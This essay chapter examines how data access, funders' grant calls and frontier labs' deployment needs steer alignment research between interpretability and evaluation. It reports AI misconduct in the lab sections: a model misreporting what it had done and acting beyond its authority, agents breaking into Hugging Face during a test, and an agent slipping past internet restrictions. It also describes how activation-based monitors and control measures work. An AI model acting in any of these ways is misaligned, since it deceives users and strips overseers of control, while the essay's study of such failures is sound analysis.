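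In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (2020), Abhishek Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan studied how research changed when images from the American Landsat satellite programme became cheaper and easier to share. They matched about 24,000 papers by more than 34,000 authors to almost 3,000 places. Better access led to more and better papers, and it helped scientists in poorer countries and at lower-ranked institutions most. Newcomers tended to study neglected regions near their homes and to introduce new topics.

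Both studies suggest that free SAEs and remote access should bring newcomers into interpretability, especially from universities without much hardware. They also suggest that cheap tools can make research more varied rather than concentrate it on the same few models. But while a scientist in Kenya can study the same Landsat images as NASA, an SAE for Gemma gives her no direct information about Claude, so newcomers may do good work on a model that few people are worried about.

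The releases of Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 and Qwen-Scope in May 2026 could provide a similar test in alignment. One could count interpretability papers on each model family before and after its tools came out, and compare the counts with those for similar models without such tools. The timing was less accidental than the Kinect's, because Google's team released its tools when people were already using the earlier set, and some of the later papers would have appeared anyway.

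### Studying the model one can afford

Choosing an affordable project is often sensible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a student could run ten good experiments on a small open-weight model for the price of one on a frontier model, and that each small-model experiment would teach her a fifth as much about the systems she cares about. Together, the ten would teach her twice as much as the one. But the price would tempt her just as much if the small-model experiments taught her nothing about those systems, however many she ran.

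Small models are most useful for learning about methods. A flaw in SAEs or probes that shows up in a small model or on artificial data should worry people at frontier labs too. Academics may even be better placed to check for such flaws. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an influential image model whose success researchers at first credited to its training objective. Three years later, controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than researchers had thought. Such experiments could come sooner if more small groups could afford them.

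Affordable models are a poor substitute when the behaviour being studied depends on abilities they lack. A model that can't tell a test from real use can't behave differently in tests, so researchers can learn little from it about evaluation awareness. They can also learn little about plans that take an agent many hours from a model that can't carry them out. In such cases, a researcher who studies the models she can afford may publish a reassuring result about them that doesn't hold for the models in use.

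She can partly check this by repeating the experiment on models of several sizes. Gemma 3's largest model has 100 times as many parameters as its smallest. If a probe works equally well across that range, she can reasonably, though not safely, expect it to work on somewhat larger models. If the result appears only in the largest model, or changes direction there, she should not extrapolate from it. NNsight lets her write an experiment for a small model on her own machine and run nearly the same code on a much larger one through NDIF. She still needs someone inside the company to run the experiment on a closed model.

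## Funders' preferences

A student might ask a funder for $9,200 to run an agent evaluation, and a new research group might ask for five salaries for three years. Funders turn down many requests, including good ones, so applicants have an incentive to propose whatever they think funders want.

### How a grant changes what people study

Funders can steer applicants simply by publishing a list of topics. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, offered about $40 million over five months for technical research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) named 21 research areas, starred eight favourites, and marked three others with a dagger to warn that few proposals on them would succeed. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those marked with a dagger and ideally choose a starred one.

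Seven of the areas concerned model transparency, including probes, new ways to find features, and interpretability benchmarks. Only one of the seven, using white-box techniques on realistic tasks, had a star. Ten other areas concerned adversarial testing and sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model pretending to be aligned during training, and six of those had stars. An applicant who could have done either kind of work therefore had a reason to favour studying behaviour. That reason was weaker than these counts suggest, because the ten included some training methods that belong to neither programme, and the eighth star went to a white-box method for estimating how often a model will do something rare.

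The terms of a grant can also favour one kind of result. *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* describes the foundation's call for methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer their reasoning to eliminate it. The methods also have to outperform baselines that don't use the model's weights. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* lists grants of $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years. This money is for interpretability, but a team that wants to label all of a model's neurons, with no particular use in mind, would find it hard to promise an improvement over those baselines, while a team with a new deception probe could run the comparison within months.

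Larger and longer grants might allow slower work. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, showed academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features and asked how each would affect their research strategy. Respondents said that both larger and longer grants would make them care less about speed. Longer grants also increased their stated willingness to take risks, but only among those with tenure. These are predictions about their own behavior, but they suggest that a three-year grant would not by itself persuade a postdoc to attempt a mechanistic interpretability project that might yield nothing.

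Funding also depends on who reads the proposals. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, said that its list of 21 research areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important research. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, which speeds up decisions but gives each grantmaker's judgement more weight. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists interpretability first among the fields of Jake Mendel, one of the funder's programme officers. But Mendel also co-recommended a very large grant to Redwood Research, which is best known for AI control, so a grantmaker's field does not reliably predict any single decision.

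A grant may influence people who never apply for one. A student who reads that an organisation has received tens of millions of dollars can expect it to hire, and may choose her courses accordingly. This seems likely, but no one has measured it well in alignment.

### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

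The update gives amounts for four recipients:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving | $160 million | Rigorous alignment research on a large scale |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Expanding its technical work |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Benchmarks, data and economic research on AI |
| An institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up | $10 million to begin with | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety |

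None of the four is best known for interpretability, but the funder picked them as examples, and it does not report how its total is split between the two programmes. Outsiders cannot work out the split from its public records either. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) found that the relevant fund listed 184 grants for 2025 and 46 so far for 2026, and some grants are not public.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorts Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants, excluding policy grants, into research areas, mostly by grant name. The total for technical safety was $28 million, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, mostly through one call for benchmarks. Funding for everything else fell from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The classification has acknowledged errors, and the $28 million is only a sixth of the total that Coefficient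 Giving now reports for 2024, which covers more kinds of work. The analysis is still fairly good evidence that a single call can dominate a year's grants.

*Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* explains why Open Philanthropy opened another call, for harder benchmarks, better evaluation science and better access for outside testers. Many governance proposals depend on knowing what models can do. For example, if a company promises to pause training when its model shows a certain ability, somebody has to test for that ability. This reason for funding evaluation has little to do with whether interpretability works.

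*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large philanthropic funder, at $34 million, with 86% going to AI. It sorted 89 organisations by cause, so an interpretability group and an evaluation group would both count as AI.

Governments have also become major funders. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a hand-built dataset of events and grants up to June 2026, puts funding for the UK's AISI at about $159 million, including money for the Alignment Project, a research programme. AISI tests models itself, and its agenda has shifted towards the risk of AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on their own. That favours evaluation, though the total does not show how much was spent on it.

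The AI Safety Fund, a joint scheme of frontier labs, has over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One of its stated aims is to enable independent, standardised evaluations. *A genealogy of AI safety* records two funding rounds, totalling $9.2 million, for biological, cyber and agentic evaluations. So the labs' shared money for outsiders has gone to evaluation, although labs employ many of the best-known interpretability researchers. Labs also take on fellows, who usually work with the lab's own staff.

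Investors have put more money into interpretability than into many other kinds of safety research. The same dataset lists $268.5 million of investment in five safety companies, including a $50 million round for Goodfire. The other four work mainly on AI security. Investors expect a return, so their funding is better evidence of likely demand than of safety benefits. They can be right that businesses will pay for interpretability tools even if those tools never catch a model with a hidden aim.

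Many organisations draw on several of these sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the labs' AI Safety Fund among the research organisation's supporters. Such a total does not show how much of the money paid for interpretability.

### What it took to redirect medical researchers

The best evidence on how much funding can change what scientists study comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues calls for research on specific topics, some as narrow as brain tumours in children, and offers about $2–3 million per call. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard economist Kyle Myers used these calls to estimate how much money scientists want in exchange for changing the direction of their research.

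The first step was to measure how close each call was to each scientist's earlier work. As Myers explains in the paper's appendix, an algorithm built to find related articles in PubMed, a database of medical papers, compared the text of the call with the scientist's publications. Its similarity score for two documents a and b is

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j))

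The sum runs over all topics j. The frequency f(j) is how common topic j is across all documents, and λ(j, x) depends on how often document x mentions it. Two documents therefore score highly if both often mention the same rare topics, so frequent mentions of Zika in both count for much more than frequent mentions of patients.

Myers then paired potential applicants with calls, which gave about 20.2 million pairs, and estimated how the chance of applying depended on similarity, the money available and the expected competition. The average chance was about 1 in 1,800. The effect of competition was hard to estimate, because whatever attracts one scientist to a call also attracts her rivals. Myers therefore first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from similarity and the features of the call, then added up the chances of her rivals to get the competition she should expect, and used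 that number in a second estimate. The price of a change in direction is the amount of money that raises a scientist's chance of applying by as much as the loss of similarity lowers it.

Scientists would accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work only for about four times the funding. An early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year and called the change "qualitatively small". Myers illustrates the size of this change with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Her next project might be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species. One standard deviation further away is a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, also tested in rhesus monkeys.

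The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So the NIH mostly got applications from people already working on nearly the same thing.

Myers also asked whether the grants changed what the winners did. Winners presumably had better proposals, so simply comparing them with losers would mislead. But each NIH institute has its own budget, so one of two equally good proposals can win while the other loses for lack of money. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers reports that winners published more than comparable losers, and that their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. A temporary shift may be enough for a funder that wants a particular vaccine, but the grants did not produce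 a lasting change of field.

Myers found that the calls attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. The estimated price may also be somewhat too high. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls for topics that scientists have neglected, so some of the money may have compensated people for working on an unpopular topic, rather than for how far the topic was from their earlier work.

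### Why switching may be cheaper in alignment

Alignment researchers can probably change direction more easily than biomedical researchers. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas someone who moves from sparse autoencoders to honeypot evaluations can keep using the same rented GPUs. Alignment researchers may also have less earlier work to give up. The applicants in one of Myers's samples had published about 17 papers each as first or last author, while many newcomers to alignment have hardly any publications.

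But equipment accounts for only part of the price, since scientists also have specialised knowledge and preferences. The move from dengue to an immunodeficiency virus also stays within one discipline, like most of the American mathematicians' moves. If researchers want a lot of money even for small moves, a funder that hopes to turn mathematicians into evaluators may still have to pay a lot.

The Schmidt call offers a rough check. Its largest grant, $1 million for the whole project, equals the extra money Myers's scientists wanted every year for a small change of topic. If the call attracts many people whose earlier papers are unrelated to interpretability, then AI researchers must need much less money to switch. If nearly all the applicants already work on probes and features, the call is mainly selecting people who had already chosen interpretability. Schmidt Sciences could find out by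 scoring how similar applicants' past papers are to the text of the call, as Myers did.

A grant can determine who stays in a young field. If two graduates are equally good, the one whose topic has funding may get a research post while the other takes a job outside AI safety. Over a few years, this will move the field towards the funder's preference without anyone in it changing their mind.

AI safety funders also pay people simply to change their focus, which Myers could not find any grant doing in 2019. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists career-transition funding for graduate study, internships or independent work, with decisions within six weeks. People receive this money when changing direction is easiest, so it can do more to redirect someone than a larger grant ten years later, when she has a laboratory and a reputation.

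### Whether money led or followed

*A genealogy of AI safety* suggests that researchers took up interpretability before funders did, which is evidence against the idea that funders made it popular. It counts only $1.04 million in grants specifically for interpretability, against $96.7 million for evaluations, and concludes that interpretability gets about 37 times as much research attention as its grants would predict.

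That ratio is very sensitive to how the dataset classifies and counts funding. The dataset counts about $76 million for government institutes in Canada, Australia, the European Union and the United States as evaluation, but counts the UK's $159 million as field-building. Counting the UK money as evaluation would raise the evaluation total to about $256 million. Open Philanthropy gave $562,128 to one interpretability professor, David Bau of Northeastern University, which is more than half of the reported total for interpretability. The dataset also keeps the Goodfire investment separate from grants and leaves out what labs spend on their own teams.

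The two hand-made classifications also differ. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations, whereas the *Brief analysis* finds about $19 million in 2024 alone. The choice of table can therefore determine which programme funders appear to favour.

The timing is more informative. *A genealogy of AI safety* also counts papers by keyword:

| Year | Interpretability papers | AI safety papers |
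|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 |

Interpretability papers increased 9.5-fold over these four years and safety papers 10.9-fold. The counts come from different searches, so the first column isn't simply a subset of the second, and both miss work that appeared only on forums. But on these figures interpretability grew about as fast as the safety field as a whole, so its growth can be explained without a special preference among funders.

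Interpretability papers increased 2.6-fold in 2025, while safety papers increased 1.7-fold. Open Philanthropy's large call for proposals can't explain much of interpretability's faster growth, because applications closed in April, decisions on full proposals could take another two months, and projects typically ran for six months to two years. The Schmidt call came even later. Earlier grants may have helped, including Open Philanthropy's first support for Bau in 2022, but they were small compared with the growth that followed.

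Funders may also have paid for a good deal of interpretability work without preferring it. Field-building, which includes fellowships, is the largest category in the dataset, at $326.1 million. When a funder pays for a fellowship whose mentors work on interpretability, the mentors rather than the funder choose the topic. According to MATS's own retrospective, about half the presentations in one cohort featured interpretability, though no funder had to request it.

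Funders may also have directed money to where capable researchers already worked, and their own accounts support this. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote before the 2025 call that a shortage of staff had limited its technical grants, but that the team had also been surprised by how few excellent, ready proposals it could find. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving says that it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. A funder in that position will tend to support whichever programme already has capable people, as interpretability did early on.

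Funders could be partly responsible for the shortage of good applicants. A researcher who has never seen a call for proposals on a topic has little reason to spend weeks on a proposal about it, and the funder may then conclude that nobody is interested. Funders also have an obvious reason to blame the applicant pool rather than their own past choices.

Funders' reading of the evidence explains the terms of their calls better than the growth of the field. In 2025 Open Philanthropy wrote that interpretability had found limited real-world use and had rarely outperformed black-box methods. It highlighted practical applications and asked for ways of finding features other than SAEs. Schmidt Sciences then made outperforming methods that lack access to model weights a condition of success, which white-box tools mostly failed to do in AuditBench. One would expect these demands from people who had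 read the results. But both funders still supported interpretability despite the disappointing results, so they must also have given weight to what it might do later, which the results can't settle.

On balance, funding seems to have followed researchers into interpretability until about 2024, though fellowship funders helped train those researchers. Evaluation started similarly. Two early evaluation groups, ARC Evals and Apollo Research, existed by 2023, and nearly all the evaluation grants in the dataset date from 2024 and 2025. The order may now be changing, as Coefficient Giving names work it wants done and then looks for people to do it. Its *Project Tailwind* calls for people to found new safety organisations, and its *Build something important* lists ideas for them, each endorsed by a grantmaker who wants to fund it.

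Coefficient Giving could test its own influence by comparing applicants to the 2025 call who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, much as MATS could test the influence of its mentors. If the rejected applicants later switched programmes or left the field more often, the money did more than help people do what they already intended.

### When a funder's preference is evidence

A student who chooses a field because it is well funded may still be responding to evidence. Grantmakers read proposals she will never see, talk to people in both interpretability and evaluation, and learn which past projects failed. If they conclude that evaluation deserves more work, their opinion may be better than hers, and she would be sensible to give it some weight.

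How much weight a funder's preference deserves as evidence depends on whether the funder would have chosen differently if the facts had been different. Suppose a student thinks interpretability and evaluation are equally likely to be the better programme. Suppose also that a funder would mark interpretability as a priority 70% of the time if it were better, and 40% of the time if evaluation were better. Seeing interpretability marked as a priority should then raise her confidence that it is better from 50% to 64%. But if the funder's advisers all work on interpretability and would recommend it whatever the facts, her confidence should stay at 50%, because the funder would be equally likely to prioritise interpretability in both cases.

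Real funders are somewhere in between. Open Philanthropy drew up its 2025 list with technical advisers. According to MATS, writing part of a future call at Coefficient Giving usually involves a long literature review and consulting many outsiders. If those outsiders know things the student doesn't, she learns some of them from the call. If they are the same people whose posts she has been reading, she is getting their opinion a second time, along with an offer of funding.

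She can make the same mistake by counting funders. Three independent stars of the kind just described would raise her estimate from 50% to 84%, but three funders who all relied on one adviser would justify only the original 64%. Funders' judgements do overlap in practice. Schmidt Sciences contributed to the labs' AI Safety Fund, and both then supported FAR.AI, so a student who treats them as separate endorsements may be counting some of the same judgement twice.

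A funder's preference is most informative when it goes against what applicants would have proposed anyway. In 2025, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the most widely studied way to find features, and Open Philanthropy could easily have filled its programme with SAE projects. Instead, it asked for alternatives. That request gave SAE researchers a better reason to reconsider their approach than another SAE grant would have given them to continue.

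## Frontier labs' deployment needs

Frontier labs also fund a lot of safety research, but unlike foundations, they have products to release. Some of their research is exploratory. Much of the rest has to answer a question about a particular model by a deadline, and this affects whom the labs hire and which projects get computing power.

### Thresholds, tests and system cards

Labs usually decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations.

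Frontier labs need capability evaluations to find out which threshold a model has reached. If the threshold concerns cyberattacks, evaluators give the model hacking tasks and see which ones it completes. An interpretability researcher who found the part of the model that writes malicious code would still have to show what the model could do with it.

Release deadlines also favour evaluation. A lab that wants to release a model in four weeks can run 3,000 honeypot trials in parallel and measure its misconduct rate within days. An attempt to explain the misconduct mechanistically might take months and yield nothing, so the lab can't plan a release around it. The deadline is therefore a non-evidential influence, in that it gives a manager a reason to fund evaluation now even if she believes that interpretability will do more for the safety of later models.

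In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI writes that quantifying risks guides its research priorities and that it uses evaluations to inform its training and launch plans. Its process now has more steps. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, in which OpenAI first trains and tests a model in isolation, then lets employees use it, and then releases it to the public, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Reviewing a model several times requires more test results than reviewing it once.

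Finally, the lab publishes a system card. Evaluators supply most of its contents, but interpretability can help when their results are ambiguous, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The next model needs a new card with many of the same tests, so evaluators have regular work and a regular place to publish it.

All this demand depends on rules that each company wrote and can change. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 and promised tougher safeguards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By contrast, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to unilaterally slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the longer list that includes this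 complaint, along with part of Amodei's reply. A lab that can release a model after an inconclusive test has less reason to pay for a better test.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. In late September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI cancelled the release because of results from internal alignment tests.

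In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the company scrapped the release because the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, not always telling users the truth about what it had and had not done. It also tended to exceed its authority by continuing a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

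Jain described a trade-off between these faults and laziness. A model that stops whenever it meets an obstacle stays within its instructions but is not much use. Astra had improved on laziness, so a test of persistence alone would have shown progress. OpenAI found the faults that came with this improvement because it also tested for honesty and for staying within bounds.

An evaluator can detect both faults without examining the model's internals, by comparing its report with a log of its actions or by giving it a task it should not finish without permission. Executives can also understand these faults, which fits Greenblatt's forecast that companies will act on misbehaviour they can see for themselves. Little safety research has affected a company's plans so directly.

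OpenAI is the only public source on this decision, which it made during a summer of incidents. In July, hundreds of its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test. Astra's test scores might not have stopped a release a year earlier. The tests also showed that Astra was less honest than its predecessor, but not why. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer, which may require knowing the cause.

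### Monitoring and incidents

Interpretability has a larger role once a model is running. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious security violation and staff can't rule this out within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

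The classifiers are a form of probe, and they suit the first check because they need little computing. A linear probe on one layer of Qwen3-8B performs 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model performs about 8 billion. If a second model of the same size read everything the first one wrote, the computing needed could nearly double. OpenAI's whole system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, and presumably the investigators use most of that.

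Probes aren't enough for monitoring on their own because even a low error rate produces many false alarms at scale. In a hypothetical case where a company's models produced 10 billion tokens a day and a probe wrongly flagged one token in a million, it would raise 10,000 false alarms a day. A second check has to read the text and decide which alarms are real. OpenAI announced its monitoring changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* under the heading of chain-of-thought monitoring, although the first check reads activations.

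In September, according to Mint, the new monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes after it had used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. This is a success, but the report doesn't specify whether the activation classifiers or the investigators detected the agent first. Until companies publish such details, outsiders can't tell how much interpretability contributed.

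Evaluation results can increase the demand for white-box tools. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and then extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. This capability evaluation result created more work for people who build probes, but making a detector fast and reliable is a different job from explaining how a model works. A researcher who joins a lab to reverse-engineer neural networks may find that the lab mostly wants classifiers.

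Incidents also lead to new tests. In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing internal use of a new model designed for long tasks because it took actions users had not permitted. Staff turned the failures they had observed into adversarial evaluations. When they improved the model's scores on these, its behaviour in real use also became safer. This is only the company's own account, but it describes a check for the main weakness of proxy tasks, which is that a better score may not mean better behaviour outside the test.

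### Legal duties to evaluate

Two laws now require some of this work. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks, including through adversarial testing. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

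In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet these laws and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI lists model evaluations, outside research, expert advice, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among its sources of evidence about risk. The list doesn't mention interpretability by name, though a white-box test could count as a model evaluation. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company also commits under the EU rules to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It has to revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if connecting the model to other systems raises the risk, so evaluators have work even when no release is due.

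A legal duty ensures that a company tests its models, but not that the tests are good. Delaney and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that companies may prefer to develop evaluations themselves to shape what regulators later expect. This could be harmless if the companies know technical details that outsiders don't. It could also produce tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass.

Regulation may also affect labs' interest in interpretability. Several jurisdictions have considered rules that would make companies explain certain automated decisions, which would give an advantage to a company that understood its models well. But that company might also worry that progress in interpretability would encourage governments to pass such rules, since legislators are unlikely to demand explanations that nobody can give. Regulation therefore gives labs a clear reason to work on evaluation but mixed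 incentives to work on interpretability.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs, on terms described in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Evaluators from an organisation such as METR (formerly ARC Evals) would have desks, badges, company computers and access similar to that of internal risk teams. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. At the end of November, Amodei called for a US law that would include such evaluators and mandatory tests by government agencies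 or licensed organisations.

If this happens, outside evaluators will no longer be limited to a model's outputs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that they would examine training processes as well as finished models. If internal risk teams can read a model's activations, outside evaluators presumably could too, and independent evaluation groups would have a reason to hire people who know how to use probes.

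### What three labs published, 2022–2024

Deployment needs seem to favour evaluation, but the labs used to publish more papers on interpretability. Delaney, Guest and Williams counted the papers for their report, which also suggested that academics are well placed to do such research. They searched a preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on making AI systems less likely to pose large-scale risks. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the single category that fitted it best.

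| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Models deliberately built to misbehave | 1 | 1% |
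| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The narrow definition of evaluation explains a little of the gap. Adding the papers on power-seeking and on models built to misbehave would bring evaluation to 13 papers, or 16%. More importantly, the study covers only papers, and labs report many evaluations in system cards. Publishing some safety research also helps attackers, whereas Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish. The counts therefore probably overstate interpretability's share of lab staff's work.

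The interpretability papers also came mostly from one company, Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 of 17 to it in their text, but their table lists 19 papers. The smaller total may be left over from an earlier version of the study, which missed some papers because of faulty code. If Anthropic produced at least 12 of the 19, its share was at least 63%, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI together produced no more than seven in two and a half years.

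Delaney and colleagues next considered how each kind of research might benefit a company's reputation, its position under regulation and the usefulness of its products, apart from any gain in safety. Few customers notice progress in interpretability, but technically skilled people do, so it may help a company hire them. Better understanding of models could also make it easier to design good ones, though it is hard to predict how. Delaney and colleagues also suggested that the number of interpretability papers might reflect Anthropic's values and history more than any general corporate incentive.

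Companies have more direct incentives to work on evaluations. Good results let a company credibly claim that its model is safe, although bad results may hurt its reputation. Evaluators often have to get the best possible performance out of a model, for example by giving it tools or training it further, and product teams can learn from what works.

In this part of the study, Delaney and colleagues reason about incentives but do not measure them, and one of their forecasts now looks wrong. They did not expect companies to become much more motivated to study models deliberately built to misbehave. Within a year, Marks, who works at Anthropic, and colleagues had published the auditing game built around such a model.

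### Company and university papers, 2020–2025

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI research from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) with research from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", and had a language model discard matches that did not concern safety or reliability. Another model sorted the remaining 1,178 papers into eight categories.

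For most comparisons they divided each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations. This is why the totals in the table are smaller than 9,439 and 1,178.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety and reliability papers | 438 (12%) | 255 (17%) |
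| Citations to all generative AI papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
| Papers on high-risk uses and harms | 217 (6%) | 67 (4%) |

Company safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and most of the testing concerned models before deployment. Few papers from companies or universities dealt with medical or financial uses, misinformation, copyright or a model's ability to persuade. Only universities still gave much attention to bias. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited more than any of the universities.

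Citation totals can depend heavily on a few papers. The dataset left out about 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. OpenAI's recorded total for all its generative AI research was 17,709, so this omission makes the company look much less influential than it was. Google DeepMind leads partly because it has more papers, 969 compared with Anthropic's 62.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' focus to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that treats the model itself as the main source of danger. A company may not want to publish evidence that its products harm users, because claimants could use it in court. But someone who sincerely worried about a model escaping human control would also concentrate on testing it before release. Both causes lead to the same papers, so the data can't be used to separate them.

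Strauss and colleagues see their findings as broadly confirming those of Delaney and colleagues, but the two studies aren't independent, because the later one reuses some of the earlier team's data. They also divide the field differently. Strauss and colleagues count "interpretability and transparency" separately from alignment, and group training on human feedback with work on deception. Both studies cover periods that end well before the summer of 2026, when monitoring and containment became urgent at several labs.

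### Whether interpretability pays for itself

Some alignment researchers suspect that labs support interpretability because it improves their products. Engineers who understand how a model works should be able to debug it and design a better one. The usual example is Hyena, a 2023 language model design whose inventors drew on interpretability research into how models recall earlier text. Potts writes that the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones researchers can use to improve models directly, although he regards this as a strength of the field.

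Others in this online argument doubt that product value explains much of interpretability's popularity. They knew of no major capability gain that researchers would have missed without interpretability, and one expected little from designs like Hyena. Steering with sparse autoencoders did not seem clearly more useful than other ways of steering a model. In their view, interpretability is popular because it offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, which much of alignment research does not. A lab's funding choices may also depend on which ideas appeal to its leaders and whether a capable person happens to be available.

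One reply to the sceptics is that interpretability may have helped indirectly, by giving engineers a better picture of how neural networks behave. Olah's work did influence how many people think about deep learning. But companies usually have little incentive to pay for benefits that their competitors can get by reading the same papers. If this is the main commercial value of interpretability, labs will probably fund too little of it.

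The publication record also counts against the product explanation. All three labs in the 2024 study sold access to language models, so they would have had similar commercial reasons to study them, yet Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. A company that found a valuable way to improve its models would also have a reason to keep it secret. Labs may publish interpretability research because they gain more in hiring than they lose by sharing it, but that is a different motive from improving the product.

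A second commercial argument is that interpretability work teaches people to train and modify neural networks, which qualifies them for well-paid engineering jobs. Labs know how to judge such work, so they may be happy to sponsor fellowships and junior posts in it, and some of the people they train may later work on products. This seems a more plausible explanation for students choosing interpretability than for labs funding it. One participant in the discussion doubted that Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers in the hope of moving them to product work, but found that motive plausible for junior posts and internships at Anthropic. Some people may instead choose interpretability because they already like machine-learning engineering and it uses their skills.

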